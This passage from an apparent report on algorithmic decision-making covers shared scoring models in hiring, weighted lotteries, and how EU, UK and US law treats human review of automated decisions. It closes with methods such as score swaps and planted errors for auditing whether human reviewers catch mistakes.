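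Creel and Hellman discuss the related principle that deciders should treat like cases alike, and they answer that people are alike only relative to a purpose. A tall man and a short woman may be equally good at making widgets but not equally suited to a men's basketball team. If a hiring tool accepts only one of two equally good widget makers, the complaint becomes that the tool serves the employer's aims less well than it could. This answer works only if the employer owes applicants nothing beyond pursuing those aims, which is the point in dispute.

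### The objection that the number of jobs is fixed

The ten-employer example also assumes that each employer accepts everyone who scores above a fixed line. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that real hiring does not work this way. A candidate can take only one job. If every employer ranks the same person first, one hires that person and the others move down the list. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without work whether or not the employers share an algorithm.

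They check this with three candidates and two firms that each hire one person. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and any given candidate comes last and is not hired in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and the candidate is not hired in 12. The chance of not being hired is one third in both cases.

Creel's later work concerns whether a human ever considers an application, not only who gets the job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting past a screening algorithm is often worth little to someone who still isn't hired, though they concede that an interview can provide practice and encouragement. They also doubt that a shared algorithm would keep the same people unemployed year after year, since any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work.

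Their objection is strong for jobs and university places, but it does not apply to goods without a fixed supply. A judge who grants one signature bond does not have one fewer to give, and a welfare agency may have to pay everyone who qualifies. In those settings, a shared error can increase the number of people who go without. Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice and medicine to future work because of this structural difference from hiring.

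A shared score can also change who is rejected. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of 1,000 candidates, firms that shared one noisy score hired weaker candidates on average than firms that used separate, equally noisy scores. So a single noisy score may leave no more people jobless, but more of them will have been rejected by mistake. Firms hired the strongest candidates on average when they shared a score that averaged all the separate ones, but somebody has to be able to afford to build all the models.

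### Do shared models reject the same people?

The best field evidence comes from pymetrics, a vendor that scores job applicants on how they play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each position, pymetrics trained a model on how at least 50 current employees played the games. The researchers treated a score below 0.5 as a recommendation to reject, which 41.8% of applications received. Pymetrics kept an applicant's results for 330 days, so someone who applied for several jobs within that period could not replace a bad result.

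Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received a recommendation to reject from all four, and among those who applied to ten, 4% received one from all ten. If every position had rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline built from the actual positions' rejection rates, and the observed rates still exceeded it for every number of applications. The 4% figure is based on few people, since only 522 applicants made exactly ten applications and about 21 of them were recommended for rejection every time.

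Rejections can cluster on the same people without the models making the same mistakes, because applicants differ in how well suited they are and even completely separate employers would often agree about them. Suppose half of all applicants are well suited and face a 20% chance of rejection at each firm, while the other half face an 80% chance. The average rejection rate is 50%, so a baseline that ignores these differences predicts that 6% of applicants will be rejected by all four firms (0.5⁴). The true figure is 21%, even though no firms share a model and their decisions about each applicant are independent.

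Bommasani and colleagues address the baseline with data from an earlier experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, the rate of rejection by every firm matched the rate expected if firms decided independently. The comparison is weak because the experimenters designed the CVs to be about equally appealing. Firms had little difference in quality to agree on, so their rejections were less likely to cluster. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the quality of the pymetrics applicants.

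The researchers found 42 models that more than one company used, but few people applied to two companies with the same model. Most of the clustering must therefore have come from different models scoring the same game results in similar ways, from real differences between applicants, or from both.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant received a favourable recommendation from at least 52 of them, but nobody applies for 495 jobs. When the researchers limited each person to jobs connected to their real applications through shared applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 under the independent baseline. The study supports the claim that one vendor's models tend to reject the same people. It doesn't show how many of those rejections were arbitrary or what recruiters did with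 the recommendations, although Bommasani and colleagues think a person without a favourable one was very unlikely to get the job.

### Weighted lotteries

If the problem is that the same people are rejected everywhere, one remedy is to vary the decisions deliberately. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose weighted lotteries for goods that cannot go to everyone who deserves them. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a fairness-based reason why a particular person should receive a good. Need or merit can give a person a claim. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, Broome thinks fairness requires giving them equal chances. If one patient's claim is slightly stronger, that patient should have a better chance, but the other should still have some chance.

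The procedure draws one person at a time. In each round,

a person's chance = their claim ÷ the sum of the claims of everyone still waiting

Suppose three unemployed people want two places on a training course. The agency measures their claims by their risk of staying out of work for a year, which a model puts at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These are also their chances in the first draw, because they add up to 1. If the first person wins, the others have chances of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60% and 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 40% in the second draw. Adding up every possible order gives:

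| Claim | Chance of a place in the lottery | Result if the top two scores win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | Place |
| 0.3 | 68% | Place |
| 0.2 | 49% | No place |

If the estimated risks are correct, the lottery is worse than the score at directing places to people who would otherwise have stayed out of work for a year. These people get 36% of the places awarded by lottery, compared with 40% of those awarded by score.

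The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. A patient with a 1% chance of survival might win a kidney over one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots only among those near the cut-off.

Jain and colleagues tested a partial lottery on Swiss unemployment records, with enough places for a quarter of the people. When they selected the people with the highest scores, 63.3% of those selected had stayed out of work for at least a year. They then gave half the places to the eighth of people with the highest scores and drew lots for the rest among the quarter of people closest to the cut-off. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

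Another version bases the lottery on model multiplicity. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different samples of the data and gave a place to everyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter. The rest entered a lottery weighted by how many models had ranked them there. With one type of model, the lottery allocated 32% of the places, and accuracy fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. The drop was small partly because the predictions were already weak, so the models could barely distinguish between people near the cutoff. A lottery would reduce accuracy more where a score separates people well.

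Hedden and Raghavan question the moral basis of the scheme. They argue that Broome finds it plausible that weaker claims deserve some chance but gives little argument for it, and that fairness might instead require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. They add that even if the ideal chances were 90% and 10%, always choosing the stronger candidate would be closer to that ideal than tossing a coin.

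Jain and colleagues reject lotteries in criminal justice because a defendant is not competing with other defendants and each case needs its own assessment. A bail court therefore needs another way to deal with arbitrary scores.

### Open and hidden lotteries

When a score depends on a random seed, the decision already involves a lottery, though nobody announces it. The developer picks the seed once, and it affects every later decision that uses the model, so an applicant rejected because of the seed will be rejected again if they reapply with the same file. An applicant's chance of success need not reflect the strength of their claim, yet the reviewer sees a precise number that seems to justify the decision.

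An institution that runs an open lottery decides in advance who enters and with what odds. It can explain to an unsuccessful applicant that several people had similar claims, that there were too few places, and that it drew lots for the last ones. It doesn't have to pretend that the winner was better. The applicant can also challenge the odds, which is impossible when nobody knows that a draw took place.

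An open lottery can prevent repeated exclusion only if each employer makes its own draw. If a vendor draws once and sells the result to ten employers, the candidate in the earlier example still faces a 50% chance of rejection by all ten. Creel and Hellman favour choosing a model at random from a group of good ones for each decision. Some employers, but not all, would then reject a candidate whom only one of the models misjudges.

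Inconsistent reviewers are not a good substitute, even though their overrides make outcomes vary. Jain and colleagues point out that human inconsistency does not give people chances according to their claims, and that social bias can concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups.

### What people think of multiplicity and lotteries

The public does not share the philosophers' liking for lotteries. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, surveyed 358 US adults about decisions such as tumour detection, tax audits and airline upgrades. Participants rated the fairness of an AI system, learned that a second system agreed with human experts just as often but gave some people different answers, and then rated the first system again.

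Overall fairness ratings did not change significantly (p = 0.70), but on a seven-point scale, ratings of the outcomes fell by 0.12 points and ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the system rose by 0.13. Philosophers and computer scientists had mostly expected the appropriateness ratings to fall. However, participants did not learn that their own result depended on the choice of model, and none mentioned encountering the same model again elsewhere, which is the situation that worries Creel and Hellman most.

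People had much firmer views about what to do when the two systems disagreed. When Meyer and colleagues asked them to choose between pairs of options, they chose a human expert in about 80% of the pairings that included one, and a random outcome in only 28%. They chose to ignore the disagreement and use the original model less than half the time, but still more often than a random outcome, even though someone who faces the system only once has no more reason to expect a good result from the original model than from randomising. Support for a human expert was stronger when the stakes were high.

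The survey asked participants about a random choice without weights for need or merit, often with no shortage to justify it, which differs from the procedure that Jain and colleagues propose. Participants were more open to randomness when the decision gave out a reward, and some suggested it for flight upgrades, where seats are limited. The survey also asked about a human expert in general, not about a bail judge or recruiter with a known record of overrides.

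## What the law requires of human review

Participants in the survey by Meyer and colleagues usually preferred a human expert when two models disagreed. Many legislatures share that preference and require a person to take part in decisions that rely on algorithms. Public bodies also have much older duties to decide rationally and, in many cases, to give reasons. A decision can meet either requirement without meeting the other. For example, a reviewer can spend an hour on a file and still decide for a bad reason.

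### The EU's ban on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An institution may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

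Under Article 22, human review after a decision is a safeguard. But if a reviewer takes part before the decision is made, Article 22 may not apply, which would free the institution from both the ban and its safeguards. This gives institutions a reason to add a reviewer who does very little.

European data protection authorities tried to close this gap with guidance. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) quotes their view that oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". Under the guidance, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant information. The guidance sets no minimum time or amount of checking.

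### When the score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

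The CJEU held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the term "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability, and that SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. The effect on applicants was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

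The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it had merely prepared the decision, and the bank could not explain a score whose method it did not know. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another act on it.

Having a bank employee make the final decision therefore doesn't necessarily make the process lawful. If the score itself counts as a decision, the agency must qualify for one of the three exceptions, and the ban applies even if the applicant never invokes it. The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring, because German law might supply a valid exception.

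The CJEU did not say how much reliance is "strong". It relied on how often refusals followed low scores, which does not show how often the scores changed the decision. If a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores, but would have refused 90 of them even if it had seen better scores, the low scores raised the refusal rate by only 5 percentage points. This difference is the algorithmic sensitivity. A court that looked only at the 95 refusals would overestimate the score's influence.

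The ruling is also harder to apply to an employer or welfare agency that calculates its own scores. One of the CJEU's two concerns no longer applies, because the applicant can ask the same institution about both the score and the decision. But the institution could still use a token reviewer to avoid Article 22, which was the court's other concern.

In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. Such an explanation gives applicants a better chance of finding a wrong entry, but explaining one model would not reveal whether an equally accurate model would have accepted them.

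Article 22 could still change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would move the article away from a ban with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. EACCNY, a transatlantic business association, noted that the European Parliament had not yet taken a position and that the existing rules stay in force until lawmakers agree on a text.

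### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

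The new wording makes explicit what the UK's data protection regulator had already advised. According to Green, the regulator warned in its guidance that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone "rubber-stamp" the result.

However, the Act also made the consequences less severe. UK institutions may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the person, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A UK lender whose reviewers approve everything unread may therefore be acting lawfully if it treats the decisions as automated and offers these safeguards.

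### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes many systems used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits and courts as high-risk. Article 14 requires their providers, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to:

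- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor how it works
- remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls "automation bias"
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

Statutes rarely name a psychological bias, and this one only requires the provider to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias. Nobody has to show that reviewers avoid it. Awareness alone may not achieve much, since even the trained physicians in Pakistan did worse when the AI's advice was wrong.

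Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers, the institutions that use AI systems. They argue that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A software company can add a warning to the screen, for instance, but the welfare agency decides whether an officer has 24 files a day or 120. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them, but it sets no limit on caseloads.

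The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. An inspector can check whether two people verified a match far more easily than whether one person remained aware of automation bias.

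None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready:

| System | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

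The rules cover older systems that private companies use only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A lender that starts using a system in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it might therefore never have to comply with Article 14.

### California's duty to corroborate

On 30 September 2026 California enacted SB 947, which limits how employers use automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said it would be the first such law in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025 as too broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

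The statute, whose text appears in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely "primarily" on its output, they must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must receive written notice that a person reviewed the decision, and can ask for a description of the data used.

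This requirement is stricter than a duty to keep a person involved, because the reviewer has to find support for the result. But the statute allows the reviewer to use either the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing an employee for scanning too few parcels, but the scanner was broken. A reviewer who checks the scan log will see the same low count and may consider the output corroborated, though a short conversation with the employee's supervisor could reveal the fault.

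According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". The enacted text permits an independent check but does not require one. The earlier requirement was closer to what helped the hotline workers in Allegheny County, who had information that the faulty tool had not affected.

Lawmakers also removed a provision that would have let workers sue for damages. California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation, and courts may order further remedies. Once the commissioner or a prosecutor shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

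### Rational decisions and fair procedures in the United States

US federal agencies must also satisfy the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, under which courts set aside "arbitrary, capricious" decisions. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and their choice. A decision fails this test if, for example, the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

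An agency that cuts off a payment because of a risk score must explain why the score justifies the cut and address important evidence against it. Showing that an official approved the decision isn't enough. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts assess the grounds the agency gave when it acted, so it can't defend the decision later with a new reason.

In this review, however, courts examine the agency's record, not how carefully the reviewer considered the case. Since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), they have generally refused to question officials about how they reached a decision unless there are strong signs of bad faith. An official could therefore approve a score without thinking, attach a competent explanation and win in court. The Act also does not cover state and county agencies, courts, private lenders or private employers, though states have similar laws for their own agencies.

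The Constitution requires federal, state and local governments to provide due process when they deprive someone of life, liberty or property. Property includes benefits to which a person is legally entitled. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a welfare agency must offer a hearing before it stops payments, and that the decision-maker must state the reasons and the evidence relied on. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the required procedure depends on what the person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and how much it would burden the government.

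In 2017, a federal court in Texas applied these principles to a score in a case that Houston's teachers' union brought against the city's school district. The district had rated teachers with a vendor's secret statistical model, and teachers could lose their jobs over low ratings. The judge let their claim of unfair procedure proceed because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. But the judge rejected their claim that the ratings were too irrational to use, since the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools that serve a legitimate aim. A teacher whose rating would differ under an equally accurate model would therefore have a better chance of challenging the model's secrecy than the rating's arbitrariness.

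### *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin applies a different test to judges who use scores in sentencing. A judge there sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after considering COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. Loomis could not examine how COMPAS weighed its inputs because the developer treated this as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016.

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A judge who considers a score must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. The score must also come with written warnings about the tool's limits.

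Green considers this contradictory. The court praised risk assessments for improving sentencing, yet upheld this sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it anyway. Risk scores cannot improve sentencing if they never change a sentence. The court partly answered this objection by permitting other uses, such as setting probation conditions or judging whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. But that last judgment is hard to separate from deciding whether to imprison someone.

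The rule also depends on judges knowing whether a score affected them. The analysts in Anthropic's trial rarely mentioned the agent when they explained choices it had influenced. A judge can sincerely list independent reasons for a sentence that would have been shorter without the score. Those reasons still help the defendant, who can challenge them on appeal, but they are weak evidence that the score made no difference.

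### How an English court might treat deference

English courts review whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether the court would have made the same decision. According to Kazim and Tomlinson, the courts had not yet applied the principles of this review to automation bias in 2023, though several of them might cover it.

The closest legal rule is the one against fettering discretion, which requires officials to exercise the judgment the law gives them. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister had refused permission to extract gravel because the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. An official who always follows a score resembles that minister. However, officials may follow a general policy if they remain willing to consider exceptions, so a high rate of agreement with the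 scores would not prove a breach.

Officials must also take account of relevant considerations. A court can correct the error if an official relies on the score and never opens a letter that the law requires them to consider. Often, though, automation bias means that the official reads the letter but still gives the score too much weight. That decision is much harder to challenge, because courts usually leave questions of weight to the official unless the result is irrational.

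Under a third principle, which courts trace to *Secretary of State for Education v Tameside* (1976), officials must take reasonable steps to find out the facts they need. This could require an official to look beyond a score, but courts generally intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiry was sufficient.

English law has no general duty to give reasons, though many statutes impose one and fairness sometimes requires it. Where the duty applies, the reasons must be intelligible and deal with the main points in dispute. "The system rated this claim high-risk" would not explain to a claimant why the official rejected their evidence.

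Kazim and Tomlinson expect proof to be the main difficulty. A claimant who can point to an ignored letter does not need to explain why the official ignored it. But a claim that officials had become too dependent on a system would probably need data on many decisions, such as evidence that every case flagged as high-risk ended badly for the person concerned. The authority may not have collected or published such data.

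### The case against relying on human oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means. Another 14 emphasise the reviewer's discretion. These include all ten documents about criminal risk assessments or Allegheny County's child-welfare score, both of which are controversial. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

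Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies assume. Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover many controversial cases, such as bail and child welfare, because a person already makes the final decision. Discretion to override recommendations does not help if reviewers override the ones they should have followed. Guidance on meaningful review usually requires that reviewers can disagree with the system, understand it and consider all the evidence. Green finds little sign that the first two improve decisions and doubts that people can reliably do the third.

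Some guidance treats a reviewer's frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. Green objects that this encourages reviewers to override the algorithm whether or not they are right to do so. If an algorithm needs many corrections, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than this critique suggests. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's workers corrected many errors, and later studies have found conditions in which people do better. A tool can also be accurate overall but fail in rare cases that a person would recognise at once. An agency might then need only a few overrides, but they could matter a great deal. Green's argument is strongest against laws that require human review but don't address whether the reviewer has the time and information to find a mistake.

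Green's second objection is that human oversight protects the institution from blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the technology blamed officers for how they had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigation rather than facial recognition, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Frontline staff faced discipline, although the department's leaders and the vendors had chosen to deploy the system.

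The GDPR places its duties on the organisation that controls the data, and SB 947 penalises the employer rather than the employee who reviewed the output. But a legally responsible organisation can still discipline a reviewer for failing at a task that nobody could do well.

### Proof before adoption

Green proposes that government agencies justify an algorithm before they use it, instead of assuming that a human reviewer will make it safe. An agency would explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision, and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It would publish this justification and could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval. Adding a reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy.

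The proposal holds agency leaders accountable for choices that reviewers do not control. It also lets the public reject a tool before it harms anyone, whereas a right to human intervention usually helps only people who know about it and have the means to use it.

Collecting the evidence could be difficult. Experiments with invented cases may not predict how staff behave under a real caseload, but a field trial uses the tool on real people before anyone has shown that it works. An agency could first run a limited trial, as Dane County did, though the public would then have to approve the trial on weaker evidence. The proposal also holds the new system to a standard that the old one may never have met. If unaided officials often decide inconsistently, a long approval process exposes people to that arbitrariness for longer. Green's proposal is also about government, so most lenders and employers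 would remain under the rules described above.

### What human review is for

Legislators rarely defend human review on accuracy alone, and one of their other reasons is dignity. Someone who loses a benefit or a job may feel that an institution has treated them as a set of data points, and research that Green cites finds that people experience evaluation by an algorithm as dehumanising. On this view, the institution owes the person the attention of someone who can understand what the decision means for them, even if the reviewer predicts no better than the model. This argument does not justify review by someone who approves files without reading them.

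Human review can also let people contest a decision. An applicant may argue that a debt belongs to someone else, that a rule does not apply, or that the institution has misunderstood an unusual career. Someone has to hear the argument, answer it and be able to change the result. Article 22 gives people the right to put their side and contest the decision. But this right helps only those who use it, and people who don't know that a score affected them are unlikely to do so.

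Some cases also involve circumstances that a model's designers did not foresee. A designer can add a field for amputation to the caregiving assessment that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe, but the next unusual case will involve something else. Green describes a similar argument by the computing researcher Reuben Binns that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics and context. Human discretion also allows inconsistency, as the bail judges showed, so a reviewer who departs from the usual result should be able to explain why the case is exceptional.

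These arguments mostly support having a capable person step in when someone objects or the facts are unusual, and give less support to requiring a routine signature on every file. Green also cites Aziz Huq's argument against a general right to a human decision, which is compatible with wanting a person to hear appeals.

### Thirty seconds and a click

Suppose a welfare system recommends stopping a claimant's unemployment benefit because the claimant probably has undeclared work. An officer with authority to disagree reads the file for thirty seconds, clicks "agree" and writes "high risk score". The officer does not open a letter from the claimant's former employer confirming that the job ended. The table shows the likely result under each rule. For SB 947, the decision is a dismissal instead of a benefit decision, and for *Loomis* it is a prison sentence.

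| Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably a solely automated decision, so the agency needs an exception and safeguards |
| UK data protection law | Probably no meaningful involvement, so the agency must offer information, a response and human intervention |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Does not apply yet. Once it does, the provider may comply if its system made proper oversight possible |
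| SB 947 | Unlawful if the reviewer looked only at the output, but perhaps lawful if thirty seconds was enough to check the data behind it |
| US review of arbitrary agency action | Probably unlawful, because the stated reason ignores important contrary evidence |
| US due process | Unlawful if the payments stop without notice and a chance for a hearing |
| *State v. Loomis* | Unlawful if the score is the only reason, but lawful if the judge gives other reasons that support the sentence |
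| English judicial review | Probably unlawful, because the officer ignored relevant evidence |

Suppose there is no letter, and the file contains recent payslips from a job the claimant did not declare. Thirty seconds may be enough to read them. If the officer cites the payslips and the claimant has had a fair chance to respond, a US or English court would have little reason to overturn the decision. The officer's involvement may also count as meaningful under data protection law, because the officer checked evidence that settles the case. Reading time is therefore a poor legal test on its own, though an officer who approves hundreds of complicated files at that speed will struggle to show that each one received real consideration.

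The decision letter will probably state only that an officer considered the case, so the claimant may never learn that the review took thirty seconds. An English claimant would usually have to prove that the officer ignored something, and a US court would usually not question the officer at all. The GDPR, by contrast, requires the agency to be able to show that it complied. SB 947 similarly makes the employer prove its case once an enforcer has shown that the employer used an automated system. An employer with no evidence of what its reviewer checked could therefore lose even if the review was careful.

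## How an institution can oversee its reviewers

An employer that must prove what its reviewer checked needs records made before the dispute began. Its managers need those records too, because an approval on file doesn't show whether reviewers catch wrong scores or let arbitrary ones determine the outcome.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several layers of oversight. A radiologist who corrects one AI-written report works in the real-time layer. In the systemic layer, someone looks for patterns across many cases and can retrain the system or reorganise the work. Oversight in the compliance layer means enforcing legal and contractual duties. Reviewers work in the real-time layer, and an institution oversees them mainly from the systemic layer.

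A hypothetical benefits office has ten reviewers. Each reads 24 files a day at 15 minutes per file, so the office decides 4,800 files in a month of 20 working days. Every file arrives with a score and a recommendation to pay or refuse.

### Swapping equally good scores

A score-swap test measures algorithmic sensitivity by randomly choosing which of two equally accurate models supplies the score a reviewer sees. Lee and colleagues ran this test on real decisions in their admissions experiment.

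The admissions estimate was imprecise because the university admitted so few applicants. An office that pays about half its claims can detect a large effect with far fewer files. For an 80% chance of detecting a sensitivity of 10 percentage points, it needs

(2.8 ÷ 0.10)² ≈ 780 files on which the models disagree

The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance level with the 80% chance of detection. If the models disagree on 30% of files, the office has to sample about 2,600 files. Sampling one file in five, it would need just under three months. Detecting a sensitivity of 5 points would take four times as many files.

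The test needs a second model but takes reviewers almost no extra time. Reviewers can't easily game it if they don't know which model produced a score, but managers can game it by choosing two models that rarely disagree by much. The office should therefore publish how often the models disagreed and by how much. Swapping the scores also can't show whether reviewers catch mistakes, because nobody knows whether either score is wrong.

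### Planting errors

The office might plant an error by giving a file a score calculated from another person's earnings. Reviewers can discover the mistake by reading the payslips in the file, which show the correct earnings.

Airports have done this for years. A system called threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener then learns that the item was fictional. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose hit rate is too low to retrain and pass a test before they resume work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

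Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the planted threats. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of the images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic in some way. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. They judged 65% unrealistic when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it was projected onto a bag. Screeners may therefore learn to spot fakes instead of weapons, in which case a high hit rate would overstate how many real threats they would catch. Reviewers in the benefits office could likewise learn to recognize planted files if every one used an old form or arrived on the first Monday of the month.

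Planting may also improve detection directly. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding trials with known targets would help. Students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and a target appeared in 10% of the ordinary trials. In the fourth experiment, the extra trials raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%, without more false alarms. One of the two letters was the target in most of the extra trials. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the rise for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could easily be due to chance.

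If the same holds for files, planting only wrong earnings will make reviewers better at spotting wrong earnings but little better at spotting a misread medical report. This is only a reasonable guess, because searching for a letter takes seconds and requires no judgment about evidence. Students benefited even without feedback, but those who received it did better overall, and Becker and colleagues recommend giving it. They also cite research in which airports that adopted threat projection detected more threats than those that did not.

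The results are useful only if someone collects them. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the programme run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and found that nearly 14% of airports reported no results in 2013. New X-ray machines had caused software problems, and some older ones could not upload data automatically. The TSA also did not analyse the results nationally, so it could have overlooked a type of threat that screeners were missing everywhere.

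#### How many errors to plant

Suppose reviewers catch about 60% of planted errors, and the office wants a 95% confidence interval that extends 10 percentage points either way. It needs

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 93 planted errors

If one file in 100 contains a planted error, the office plants 48 a month and reaches 93 in about two months. But each reviewer sees only about five a month, so an equally precise estimate for one person would take more than a year and a half. After ten planted errors, the interval for one reviewer extends about 30 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one. Early results can guide training and caseloads for the whole office, but they are a poor basis for appraising individual reviewers.

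A reviewer can also raise their catch rate by overriding every score that looks slightly odd, so the office has to check the overrides as well.

### Auditing agreements as well as overrides

Suppose three reviewers each receive the same 1,000 cases, 50 of which have wrong scores. Each score leads to a yes-or-no recommendation, so overriding the recommendation corrects the decision if the score was wrong and makes it wrong if the score was right.

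| Reviewer | Override rate | Wrong scores corrected | Right scores reversed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides exactly the 50 wrong scores | 5% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 50 cases at random | 5% | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |
| Never overrides | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50 |

On average, the random reviewer corrects 2.5 of the wrong scores and misses 47.5. The reviewer also reverses 47.5 right scores, which brings the total to 95 errors, almost twice as many as with no review. A manager who looked only at override rates could not tell this reviewer from the perfect one.

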